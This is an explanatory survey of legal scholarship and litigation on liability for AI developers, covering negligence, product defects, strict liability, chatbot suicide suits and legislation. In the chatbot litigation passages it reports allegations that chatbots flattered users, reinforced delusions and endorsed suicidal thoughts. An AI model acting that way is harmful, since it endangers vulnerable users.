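# Scholarly proposals to hold AI developers liable for defective products or without fault

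## Negligence, product defects and strict liability, and whether software counts as a product

Tort law lets a person who suffers harm sue whoever caused it for money. In the United States, judges in each state have built most of it case by case, and the ordinary rule for accidents is negligence, under which the victim wins only by proving that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. This is hard to prove against the developer of an AI system, because the developer makes the important choices about training data, testing and safeguards internally.

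Legal scholars have proposed several ways to make companies pay for harm caused by AI. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, would have courts treat AI systems as products and hold their makers liable for defects. Bryan Choi would adapt the doctrine that holds carmakers liable when a car fails to protect people adequately in a crash. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin would replace lawsuits over driverless-car injuries with a fund that manufacturers pay for. Gabriel Weil would use strict liability and punitive damages to address the risk of catastrophe.

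### What an injured pedestrian has to prove

Suppose a company builds wheeled delivery robots that steer themselves along the sidewalk, and leases them to grocery stores. One robot turns a corner at dusk and knocks down a pedestrian, breaking her hip. Her medical bills, lost wages and pain come to $100,000. She can try three claims against the company.

In negligence, the pedestrian must show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused her injury, and that she suffered real harm. Most disputes are over reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident, and L is the loss. Suppose a second sensor costs $40 per robot and lowers the chance that a robot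 injures someone from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. If the average injury is $100,000, the sensor cuts the expected harm from $100 to $20 per robot. A company that leaves it out is negligent, because the $80 reduction in expected harm exceeds the $40 cost. If the sensor cost $200, leaving it out would be reasonable, and the pedestrian would bear her own losses.

A products liability claim focuses more on the robot than on the company. The pedestrian must prove that the robot is a product, that it was defective when it left the maker, and that the defect caused her injury. She doesn't need a contract with the maker. Sharkey recounts that courts let only the direct buyer sue until *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early twentieth-century case about a car, opened the way for claims by drivers and even pedestrians.

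Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, she has to prove only that the activity caused the kind of harm that makes it dangerous, not that anyone was careless or that a product was defective. Very few activities qualify. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practitioners that publishes influential summaries of the law called *Restatements*, reserves the category for activities that are not in common use and that carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Blasting with explosives is the standard example. A sidewalk robot with good sensors and a low top speed would almost certainly not qualify, but Weil argues that training and deploying the most capable AI models does.

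### Defects, and why a design claim resembles negligence

Products liability deserves its reputation for strictness in the case of manufacturing defects, where one unit departs from its own blueprint. If the pedestrian's robot left the factory with a loose brake cable, the maker is liable, however good its quality control. Sharkey gives the example of a soda bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass, and lists the reasons courts found persuasive: the manufacturer can better test its goods, it can spread losses through insurance or prices, and a victim would struggle to reconstruct what went wrong on an assembly line.

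A design defect is a flaw in the blueprint that every unit shares, such as a single forward camera that cannot detect a dark coat at dusk. A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a risk that is not obvious, such as never telling the stores that the camera fails in rain. Courts judge warnings by what was reasonable.

Software rarely has manufacturing defects, because its copies are identical. If the robot's vision model misjudges pedestrians at dusk, it does so in the whole fleet. Most complaints about AI therefore concern design defects, for which liability is much less strict than for manufacturing defects.

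Courts have two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, which the American Law Institute adopted in 1965, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. The maker's diligence and the cost of a safer design are irrelevant. But ordinary users have no settled expectations about many complex machines. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court confined the test to cases where everyday experience is enough to judge the design, and few people have everyday experience of how a neural network should perform in conditions such as low light.

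Most courts now judge designs by some form of the risk-utility test, in which jurors weigh a design's dangers against its benefits, compared with a feasible safer design. In 1998 the American Law Institute went further and required the victim to identify a reasonable alternative design, one that keeps the useful features while reducing the risk. Few courts have fully adopted that requirement, according to Sharkey, who calls the risk-utility test "negligence-inflected".

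In the robot example, the pedestrian's defect claim depends on the same comparison as her negligence claim, with the same figures. Her expert proposes a second sensor as the safer design, and the jury compares its $40 cost with the $80 of harm it would have prevented. Had the only available sensor cost $200, she would have lost both claims. Calling an AI system a product therefore does not by itself make its developer strictly liable.

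The product-defect label still has consequences. The victim can prove her case from the robot's behavior and an engineer's alternative design, without showing who at the company knew what and when. A seller further down the supply chain may be liable for the defect along with the maker. Some states also shift the burden of proof. In California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks once the victim shows that the design caused the injury. That shift could decide cases involving systems as opaque as neural networks.

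### The economic case for making the company pay

Law and economics scholars justify liability mainly by its effect on behavior before an accident. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose a store's robot hits a pedestrian after dark. The pedestrian could have worn reflective clothing, the store could have kept the robot indoors at night, or the company that made the robot could have fitted a sensor or sent a software update to the whole fleet. If the update is the cheapest of these precautions, the company should be liable, and it will then have a reason to send the update because doing so costs less than paying damages. Sharkey makes this idea the core of her proposal for AI.

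That reasoning settles who should pay but not whether payment should depend on fault. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, addressed the second question in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Harm depends on both how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. Both rules can lead people to take the right amount of care, and under either one the company installs the $40 sensor. The rules differ in who bears the remaining $20 of expected harm per robot. Under negligence a careful company owes nothing for it, so pedestrians bear it, whereas under strict liability the company bears it and adds it to the lease price.

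Suppose that on one crowded street a robot is worth only $15 more than it costs to build and run, including the sensor. Under negligence the company deploys it, gaining $15 but exposing pedestrians to $20 of expected harm, for a net social loss of $5. Under strict liability the company doesn't deploy it. On a quieter route, where the surplus is $50, the company deploys the robot under either rule. Courts applying negligence could in principle correct the crowded-street outcome by asking whether the company should have run fewer robots, but they seldom know enough to do so, and in Shavell's model they consider only how much care the company took.

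The risk-utility test leaves the same gap. Once the sensor is in place, the design is no longer defective, so people on the sidewalk bear the remaining $20 of harm. Making AI developers pay for the harm that remains after all sensible precautions requires something other than an ordinary design-defect claim.

Shavell's argument has limits that matter for AI. Pedestrians also choose how much to walk, and strict liability gives them no reason to walk less, so neither strict liability nor negligence gets both sides' activity right. The case for strict liability is strongest when the victims are bystanders. Customers who understand a product's dangers will pay less for it, which gives the seller a reason to reduce those dangers even without strict liability, but bystanders have no such influence. The argument also assumes that the defendant can pay for the harm it causes, which is doubtful for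 the largest disasters.

### Why courts kept software out

Products liability applies only to products. The pedestrian injured by a robot can easily meet this requirement, since a robot is a physical thing whatever code it runs. The requirement is harder to meet when the harm comes through software alone, as with a chatbot.

Courts hesitated to treat software as a product partly because product liability law developed around tangible goods. The 1965 *Restatement* lists a car, a water heater and a chair among its examples, and the 1998 version defines a product as tangible personal property, with room for close analogies such as electricity. Judges also excluded services, because they did not want to hold doctors, accountants or architects strictly liable for advice given with reasonable care. Software written for one client resembles such a service, while mass-marketed software is more like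 a good, a distinction the 1998 *Restatement* draws by analogy with commercial law.

Treating information as a product raised a separate concern about free expression. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected product liability claims by people who had fallen gravely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The judges reasoned that the book's ideas were not a product, even if its paper and print might be. They distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to do its intended job might also be a product. Later courts relied on the case to reject claims over travel guides, nursing textbooks and diet books. A chatbot that misidentifies a mushroom could be compared to either the encyclopedia or the charts.

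Most victims of bad software lose money or data rather than suffer physical injury, and tort law imposes no general duty to avoid causing purely economic loss. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, gives the example of a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in 2024, which disabled computers around the world and caused roughly $10 billion in losses. He thinks treating software as a product is the wrong remedy, because such losses spread far beyond the developer's customers and could ruin the developer. He would instead treat software development as a profession, with malpractice-like duties to those in or close to a contract with the developer. His objection to product treatment is serious where the loss is economic, but it has less force for physical injury, where a general duty of care already exists.

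### Garcia and the chatbot cases

In the most important ruling on chatbots so far, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando let product liability claims proceed on May 21, 2025. Megan Garcia had sued the maker of Character.AI, an app on which users chat with invented characters, after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. The company argued that the app was a service, relying on the theory that software is not a product, which McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe as the prevailing one.

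Garcia objected both to what the characters had said about sex and suicide and to how the company had built the app: it did not confirm users' ages, it gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and its characters were programmed with human mannerisms. Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app, but not to the extent that they arose from ideas or expressions within it. She drew on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a Florida court had treated a ride-hailing app as a product after a pedestrian blamed its design for distracting a driver. She also allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component part, a theory that could apply to any company whose model runs inside another firm's application. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit, but Conway was not prepared, at that stage,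 to hold that the chatbot's output is speech.

The ruling is well known but narrow. One trial judge made it under Florida law on a motion to dismiss, when a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. The case then settled before any appeals court could review it, according to scenarica in *the warning label*. The distinction between app and expression is also much easier to draw for a missing age check than for a language model's tendency to agree with a suicidal user, because in the second case the alleged defect consists of words.

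Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practitioners, groups *Garcia* with the social media addiction litigation, in which a federal court examined the platforms feature by feature, and concludes that courts are extending that approach to AI systems. The National Law Review reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT's "sycophantic design" reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Google argued in another suicide case that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable targets for products liability. A ruling of April 13, 2026 let a murder-suicide suit against OpenAI continue but did not resolve whether products liability applies to chatbots. The Answer San Diego's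 *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains that the dispute was over a parallel suit in state court.

### Legislation in Europe and in Congress

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive. The victim must prove defect, damage and causation but not fault, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or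 supplied outside commercial activity. Mere information is still not a product, so the problem of separating information from products, raised by the mushroom books, remains in Europe too.

A comparable bill before the U.S. Senate, the *AI LEAD Act*, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court on any of four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty, or a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous". "Design" would cover the choice of training data and the system's unexpected behaviors. Harm would include financial and reputational injury, well beyond what tort law usually compensates.

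A victim claiming careless design would have to prove negligence and, unless the design is manifestly unreasonable, also show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The fourth ground imposes strict liability, so the developer would be liable even if it had taken all possible care. Its wording comes from the 1965 *Restatement*, and the drafters applied the alternative-design requirement only to the first ground. Much would depend on whether judges allowed design claims under the fourth ground. If they limited it to products that depart from their intended design, it would hardly apply to AI.

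Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill on September 29, 2025, and it has made little progress since. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* overview shows it in the Judiciary Committee, and PRIA's *AI LEAD Act* page lists two more cosponsors from March 2026 and no roll-call votes. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed its status as "Introduced" on August 3, 2026. The tracker also includes a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis that would instead give some AI developers immunity from civil suits if they meet certain conditions.

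Two narrower proposals followed in the fall. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Under the CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan proposed, third parties could bring suits against the developers of AI more easily (Wu, October 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

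## Liability for defective AI: Sharkey's products framework and Choi's crashworthy code

Until legislators settle the question, judges will have to decide AI injury cases under existing doctrines. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, thinks those doctrines are adequate. Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado who has also taught computer science, thinks the debate has held software to the impossible standard of never failing. Under both proposals, the victim still has to prove a defect.

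### Lawsuits as a source of information

Sharkey developed her approach by studying online shopping. If a laptop battery from an online marketplace explodes, the buyer may have no practical way to sue the seller, which is often a small firm abroad. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for such a battery. *Products Liability in the Digital Age* (Sharkey 2022) explains platform liability on the ground that platforms are the cheapest cost avoiders, and finds the same reasoning in earlier cases on automobiles and mass-produced goods.

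Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, applies this history to systems that keep changing after release. She argues that regulators know little about a new technology, so writing rules early may block useful products and miss the real dangers, while waiting leaves the public exposed. Sharkey would let injured people sue during this transitional period. Their lawyers can demand test results and internal reports, and the prospect of such suits gives companies a reason to look for dangers themselves. Regulators can later use what they learn from the cases to write general rules. She compares AI to fracking, whose risks to groundwater were so uncertain at first that nobody could have written ideal rules in advance.

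Sharkey uses drug regulation as a model for handling products whose risks emerge in use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires three phases of clinical trials before it approves a drug, but many side effects appear only when a larger and more varied population takes it. A manufacturer that learns of a new danger should take the evidence to the FDA, which can require a new warning. If the manufacturer keeps quiet, patients should be able to sue.

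Companies often argue that federal approval bars state lawsuits, a defense called preemption. Sharkey would have courts ask whether the suit rests on evidence of risk that the agency had not considered. Suppose the FDA approves an AI tool for reading chest scans, and hospitals later discover that it misses tumors in images from one brand of scanner. Under Sharkey's test, a court should allow a suit based on that discovery, unless the FDA had already weighed the scanner problem and approved the tool anyway.

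Whether claims can proceed also depends on how closely the FDA reviewed a device before it was sold. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most claims over devices that had passed the agency's full premarket review, which took an average of 1,200 hours. If a device resembles an existing one, the agency can clear it in about 20 hours, and claims over it survive. In 2023 the FDA outlined a way for makers of AI devices to get planned changes approved in advance, so they don't have to apply again for each update. Sharkey concludes that lighter review of this kind should leave more room for lawsuits.

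General-purpose AI has no American equivalent of the FDA, which weakens the analogy. Drug suits add to the evidence from clinical trials, and an agency can act on the result. A suit over a chatbot may be the first outside examination of the product, and if the parties settle early, as they did in *Garcia*, little may become public. Sharkey doesn't want regulators to wait indefinitely. She points out that while the FDA hesitated over home genetic tests, the testing company 23andMe built up a large private store of genetic data that gave it an advantage over later rivals.

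Sharkey also expects liability insurers to help, because they see claims from many companies and can advise customers on reducing risk. Whether they will do this for AI is uncertain. She finds it curious that the maker of IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI diagnostic device the FDA authorized, carries malpractice insurance, the kind doctors buy.

Reviewing Sharkey's article for the online law journal Jotwell in 2025, Ifeoma Ajunwa called it a useful stopgap but feared that developers would "break things and pay damages later". She also doubted that products liability could compensate people for damage to their reputation or for demeaning portrayals, which are hard to value in money. Sharkey herself says such harms are not classic products liability harms.

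### Who answers for what a user adds

Users of a chatbot or image generator help produce its output, so a developer can blame them when the output does harm. Sharkey's answer draws on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019). Manufacturers had sold the U.S. Navy "bare-metal" pumps, turbines and blowers, and the Navy later added asbestos parts. Two sailors developed cancer, and their families sued the equipment makers for failing to warn them. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the equipment makers could have a duty to warn. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that they would often be better placed to warn than the makers of the parts. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in dissent, thought that the parts makers understood the risk best.

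Sharkey emphasizes that the judges in both opinions asked who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. A court could ask the same about a developer and a user, without working out how much each contributed to a particular output. In her *Lawfare* essay, she argues that the maker of an image generator may have to add warnings or safeguards once it learns that people are training the model further on child sexual abuse material. She also concludes from the case that testing before release does not end a developer's responsibility.

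The decision supports less than Sharkey claims. Sharkey presents it as a ruling on state tort law, but the Court decided it under federal maritime law, which does not bind state courts in ordinary injury cases. The majority also imposed a duty only where the equipment required the added part and the maker had reason to know of the danger and no reason to believe that users would realize it. It was not enough that a dangerous addition was foreseeable. An image generator does not require anyone to train it on abuse images, and the people who do so know the danger. The case fits better where a model cannot work without patient data and the hospital that buys it cannot know that the combination is unsafe.

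The shared test also doesn't settle much, since the justices who used it reached opposite results. Sharkey says the test lets courts get around the opacity of AI systems, but they would still have to decide which precaution would have prevented the injury and what it would have cost. Experts may disagree on those questions when the model is opaque.

### Why Choi gives up on crash-free code

Choi's *Crashworthy Code* (2019) starts from the same difficulty of judging a design, but in ordinary software. It covers "cyber-physical" systems, such as self-driving cars, delivery drones and networked medical devices, in which a programming error can injure someone.

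Margot Kaminski's 2019 review in Jotwell describes three camps that Choi rejects. The first wants companies to pay for every accident that their autonomous software causes, through strict liability or no-fault insurance, because they can best prevent accidents and spread the cost. Choi considers neither practicable. The second wants immunity, often in exchange for agency oversight, so that lawsuits don't destroy a valuable industry. Immunity leaves victims to bear losses that better design could have reduced. The third trusts courts to handle these cases under existing negligence and products liability law. Choi agrees that courts can adapt, but says that this camp has not explained how.

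Most software is too complex to test completely. A program with 100 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2<sup>100</sup> possible combinations, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need some 40 trillion years to finish, so programmers test only a tiny sample. Choi (2024) notes in *AI Malpractice* that even running every line of code at least once does not show that the program is correct, because a line may work in one situation and fail in another.

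A jury cannot apply Learned Hand's formula, the usual way of judging care, if nobody can say how much another month of testing would have lowered the chance of a crash. A careful company could spend heavily on quality control and, in Choi's words, "still emerge with errors so basic a jury would be appalled". He concludes that damages for failing to prevent crashes would delay useful machines without improving the code.

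### Paying for the avoidable part of an injury

Choi found his alternative in the car litigation of the 1960s. Carmakers had argued that cars were not built for colliding, so they owed nothing for injuries in a crash that someone else caused. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a head-on collision had driven the steering column of a Chevrolet Corvair into the driver's head. The driver claimed that the car's design had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the collision. A federal appeals court ruled that collisions are foreseeable and that carmakers must take reasonable care to design against needless injury in them. The trade magazine Automotive Testing Technology International complains that the doctrine lets untrained jurors second-guess the engineers who ran the maker's crash tests.

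Fault tolerance, which means designing a system to stay safe after part of it fails, is the software equivalent of a safer steering column. Choi would have courts accept that software crashes and ask only whether the maker built in adequate fault tolerance.

Suppose the navigation program of a delivery robot freezes on a steep street. The robot rolls downhill and hits a pedestrian, whose injuries cost $1 million. A separate monitoring program could have detected that the navigation program had stopped responding and applied the brakes. The robot would then have hit her at low speed, and her injuries would have cost $200,000. The maker owes her the difference, $800,000.

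The jury in this case has to decide whether a reasonable design would have included the monitor, not whether more testing would have caught the bug. If one robot in 50,000 has such an accident, the monitor prevents an average of $16 of harm per robot. Leaving out a monitor that costs $10 per robot is therefore a defect, but leaving out one that costs $25 probably is not.

Courts in car cases have also disagreed about who must prove the $200,000 figure. Some require the victim to prove which injuries the defect added. Under the 1998 *Restatement*, a victim who proves that the defect made her injuries worse can recover for all of them if the evidence is not enough to separate the added harm from the rest. The robot's maker would then owe the full $1 million. Separating the harm may be easier for software than it was for cars, since engineers can often replay the robot's logs in a simulation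 with the monitor switched on.

The comparison with cars does not hold for the other $200,000. A driver in Larsen's position could try to recover the unavoidable part of his losses from whoever caused the collision, but the pedestrian has nobody else to sue, because the company that left out the monitor also wrote the program that froze. If the company had fitted the monitor, it would have owed her nothing for an accident that its own code caused.

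Choi accepts this because he thinks liability for the crash itself would not improve the code. Shavell's distinction between care and activity suggests a reply. A company that cannot write better code can still keep its robots off steep streets, and it has more reason to do so if it must pay for every crash.

### When nothing crashes

When a chatbot encourages a suicidal user, the program is still running as its developer built it, so there is no crash or missing signal to trigger a monitor. Whether crashworthiness applies to such systems depends on whether a safeguard can detect trouble before the harm is complete.

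When an AI system acts in the physical world, safeguards can often prevent harm even if the model registers no error. If a hospital's AI agent orders ten times the right dose of a drug, a simple dose limit can block the order. Requiring a person to approve irreversible steps works similarly. A jury could judge these precautions much as it would judge a monitor on a robot.

Crashworthiness is harder to apply to conversation. A developer can run a second model that looks for signs of suicidal thinking and ends the exchange or directs the user to a crisis line, and a jury could ask whether a reasonable developer would have done so. But the second model also makes mistakes, and a dangerous conversation may develop over weeks with no clear moment of failure. A death also cannot be partly prevented, so the developer would owe full damages if the safeguard would have saved the user and nothing otherwise.

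Crashworthy design does not address some harms. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi separates harm from incorrect output, such as a self-driving car's collision, from harm that arises because a system accurately reproduces an existing pattern. His examples of the latter include credit scores that predict repayment correctly and thereby reinforce existing inequality. Such a system has no error for the design to tolerate, so the objection is to the decision to use it.

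### The product, the professional and the reasonable computer

Choi's 2024 article turns from the code to the people who build AI. He criticizes products liability for treating an AI system as a self-contained object and playing down the human work behind it. He says this shortcut works best when the cause of a failure is easy to understand.

Choi considers malpractice law as an alternative. Jurors in an ordinary negligence case may decide that a whole industry's habits are unreasonable, but in a malpractice case they may ask only whether the defendant departed from the profession's customary practices, which can include a minority school of thought. Choi would reserve this treatment for work that meets three conditions: it depends on judgment because the science is uncertain, serious harm is unavoidable even when practitioners are competent, and society cannot do without it. In medicine,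 the familiar case, jurors who see a dead patient may blame the doctor too readily, although some patients die under good care.

He had earlier argued that software developers meet these conditions, but he is less sure about AI developers. They choose the training method and some settings partly by trial and error, and harm is unavoidable. But they can measure a model's errors more easily than programmers can measure errors in conventional code, so experts may come to agree on standards. He also thought in 2024 that society could still do without AI.

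Choi therefore recommends strict liability for now. As AI becomes part of ordinary life, he would have courts move to malpractice where experts still rely on judgment, and to ordinary negligence where they agree. His precedent is aviation, which the American Law Institute classed as ultrahazardous in 1938, partly because flying was not yet a common or essential means of transport. A drawback is that developers' liability would loosen just as more people became exposed to their systems. Choi's position was not entirely settled. In a later essay from 2024, quoted in Slashdot's *Can AI Developers Be Held Liable for Negligence?*, he says that a negligence-based approach "is needed" because it directs attention to the people responsible.

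Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2024, shares Choi's preference for strict liability in the near term but shows how a malpractice standard could help OpenAI. The company described ChatGPT's risks in a March 2023 publication, so under ordinary negligence a jury could find that it foresaw them and did too little. Under a customary standard, OpenAI could plausibly answer that it was doing more than most comparable companies. Crootof also worries that judges would have to decide when a service has become "essential" and that later courts would find their answers hard to undo. Malpractice standards are easier to defend where a profession disciplines its members, but Sharma (2025) points out that Choi stops short of proposing that AI engineers organize as a profession.

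Sharkey replies that courts can still consider human work under products liability. A victim can cite the developer's choice of settings, its cleaning of the training data and its testing as evidence of a defect. This answers the charge that her framework ignores developers, but not Choi's doubt about whether jurors can understand why an AI system failed. Her better argument comes from Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky, who favor products liability for insecure software because it focuses on the product rather than on whether the company followed convention. A company in an industry with poor practices could follow convention and still sell a product that a feasible change would have made safer.

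In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), Ryan Abbott instead proposes judging a machine's conduct by the standard that applies to people if its supplier can show that it is safer than a reasonable person. He argues that strict liability would discourage companies from replacing human drivers with safer automated ones. He adds that the law should stop treating computers as inert tools because they increasingly do what people used to do.

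Abbott and Sharkey would treat differently a case in which an automated car hits a child who runs into the road from behind a parked truck. Abbott would not hold the car's maker liable if no careful human driver could have stopped in time. Sharkey would let the victim show that a feasible change to the sensors or software would have allowed the car to stop. She adds that drivers may come to expect automated cars to be far safer than human drivers, and a car that falls short of that expectation could then be defective. In response to Abbott's fear of strict liability, she says the usual risk-utility test is already close to negligence.

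### Different rules for different harms

By 2026 Sharkey no longer presented products liability as the framework for AI in general. In *Untangling AI Liability*, released that February, Abraham and Sharkey argue that treating all AI as a product will usually be unworkable, as will treating all of it as a service or giving all of it immunity. They would choose among negligence, products liability, strict liability and legislation according to how the AI is used and the type of harm. They also think scholars have exaggerated the problem of opacity, because courts can often judge a car's design or a company's conduct by an objective standard without reconstructing how the AI reached its decision.

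Other scholars fill in parts of such a scheme differently. Kyle Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries from the use of AI systems, regardless of fault. Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, for the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that many AI products are built on. A single model may steer a robot, answer medical questions and write a false story about a politician. Its developer could face a different rule for each use, and courts would have to decide where one use ends and the next begins.

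Mark Geistfeld, Sharkey's colleague at New York University, raised a separate problem in July 2026. The 1998 *Restatement* treats a malfunction as a departure from what the maker intended, and makes the maker strictly liable for it. This works for an airbag, which the maker designs to inflate under specified physical conditions. The airbag has not malfunctioned if it meets its specification and a passenger still gets hurt. But AI developers often define a safety feature by its result, such as not crashing or filtering out harmful content, so every failure departs from what they intended, however carefully they designed the system.

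Geistfeld calls the result a "perfection tax". If one company's chatbot has a filter that stops 99 percent of dangerous answers and a competitor's has no filter, the first company would be strictly liable for the 1 percent that get through. Someone harmed by the competitor's chatbot would have to prove that its design was defective. So the law would penalize the company that had tried to make its product safer, and the same could happen to a robot maker that installed the monitor Choi wants.

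To avoid this, Geistfeld would return to what he considers the original meaning of the 1965 *Restatement*, which rests on consumer expectations rather than the maker's intentions. People who have been adequately warned do not expect a filter to catch everything, so a single failure would not prove a defect. This approach can still compare risks and benefits. Most courts have already built that comparison into the consumer expectations test, according to NYU Law's *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI*, which describes his casebook.

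Geistfeld's views may carry weight beyond the universities because he is the reporter, or lead drafter, of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. Choi is an adviser to the project, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. The problem with Geistfeld's solution is that developers write the warnings. If a general notice that the system makes mistakes were enough, few failures would fall below what users expect. Courts would have to insist on warnings about specific dangers, and they would still have to decide how to treat bystanders, such as a pedestrian on the sidewalk, who never saw a warning.

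## Manufacturers paying for every driverless-car injury: Abraham and Rabin

Sharkey and Geistfeld disagree about what makes an AI product defective, but both would still require most victims to prove a defect. Abraham and Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, would drop that requirement for driverless cars. They model their proposal on workers' compensation, under which injured employees collect set benefits without proving fault and give up the right to sue their employer. Their system, Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility (MER), would make a similar exchange with people hurt by driverless cars, and manufacturers would pay for it.

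### Why they give up on defects

MER would apply only to highly automated vehicles, which drive themselves without needing a human ready to take over, either in some conditions (Level 4 on the industry's scale) or in all (Level 5). At Level 3, a person must take back control when alerted. Abraham and Rabin think existing law can handle Level 3, though sometimes with difficulty. If the takeover alert does not sound when it should, the car has a manufacturing defect. If the software did not predict that the driver would be needed, a jury can consider whether it should have.

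Once nobody is driving, warnings lose most of their purpose because the occupants can't act on them. That leaves claims of defective design. If a car's cameras miss a cyclist against a low sun and the car hits her, she would usually have to identify a feasible design that would have detected her to win. Abraham and Rabin expect this to get harder as manufacturers come to use similar software, which leaves fewer alternatives to point to, and as the software keeps changing based on experience on the road. Manufacturers may also claim the software's details as trade secrets.

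Such disputes are expensive to resolve. Abraham and Rabin cite a 1987 RAND study in which legal fees took 45 cents of every dollar spent on car-injury litigation, and a 1991 RAND estimate that a true no-fault system would use only about seven cents. They admit that onboard recorders may make some crashes easier to explain. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey are less pessimistic about courts' ability to judge a car's design.

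### "Twice as safe" and common enterprise liability

Geistfeld proposed in 2017 to keep the defect test but apply it to the whole fleet, since one operating system in effect drives every car in it. A manufacturer would not be liable for the design if testing before sale showed its cars to be at least twice as safe as conventional ones and the manufacturer warned buyers about the remaining risk.

Abraham and Rabin consider Geistfeld's test too lenient because driverless cars, according to some forecasts, will cut accidents by 80 to 90 percent. If conventional cars injured 100 people over a given distance and the best driverless car injured 15, a company whose cars injured 45 would pass the test with a design three times as dangerous as the best one. They add that courts have never judged a design against an obsolete one. For example, an MRI machine can be defective even if it is twice as safe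 as the X-ray machine it replaces.

The criticism is fair for a mature market, but Geistfeld offered his standard for the transition and expected a different one to follow. MER would not start until the transition was well under way, so a legislature could adopt his standard first and MER later. Streetsblog SF's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026) describes a plan from the safety campaigners Families for Safe Streets, under which regulators would allow full deployment only after cars had met safety requirements at each stage of testing.

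Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, comes closer to MER. He imagines a car programmed to avoid hitting people at all costs. When a woman runs into the road, the car could swerve into a wall, a crash its occupants would probably survive. Instead it brakes gently and hits her, and nobody can trace this to a flaw in the car. Vladeck would have courts impose strict liability jointly on the carmaker and the companies that supplied the parts and code, so she could collect full damages from any of them. He calls this a variation on "common enterprise" liability.

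Vladeck confines his rule to accidents that nobody can reasonably attribute to a defect and keeps products liability for the rest, although Abraham and Rabin describe the rule as covering all injuries from driverless cars. His version would therefore leave the parties arguing over whether a crash was inexplicable. Abraham and Rabin see no need to make suppliers liable to victims, because a carmaker can estimate how often a supplier's sensors will fail and negotiate a lower price or a promise of reimbursement. Vladeck rejects no-fault compensation because the no-fault insurance laws of the 1970s and 1980s did not save money as expected. Abraham and Rabin reply that those laws dealt with human drivers and bore little resemblance to MER.

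### How MER would work

Congress would have to create MER through a federal law that overrides state rules, so that benefits would be the same in every state. The system would start when 25 percent of registered vehicles were highly automated, and driverless cars would stay under ordinary tort law until then. Abraham and Rabin call the 25 percent figure a placeholder. They considered letting manufacturers opt in earlier, but feared that a company facing many lawsuits over a bad design would join to save money instead of fixing the design.

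MER would cover any bodily injury "arising out of the operation" of a highly automated vehicle, whether the victim was an occupant, a pedestrian or a cyclist. A cyclist caught between two driverless cars could choose which one to claim against. Someone who stepped directly in front of a car, or rode into the back of one that was stopping properly, would get nothing, because the car's operation would not count as the cause of the injury.

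The scheme would not pay for property damage, for which owners can buy their own insurance. It also would not cover injuries caused by an owner's negligence, such as skipping software updates or maintenance, though the fund would have to prove the negligence. Crashes caused by an owner's modifications to the car would also be excluded.

In return, victims would lose nearly all their claims against manufacturers and parts suppliers, including suits over failed brakes and even crashworthiness suits like Larsen's. They could still sue outsiders, such as a hacker or a vandal who drops a rock from an overpass. They could also seek punitive damages where state law allows them, because Abraham and Rabin doubt that compensation alone deters the worst misconduct.

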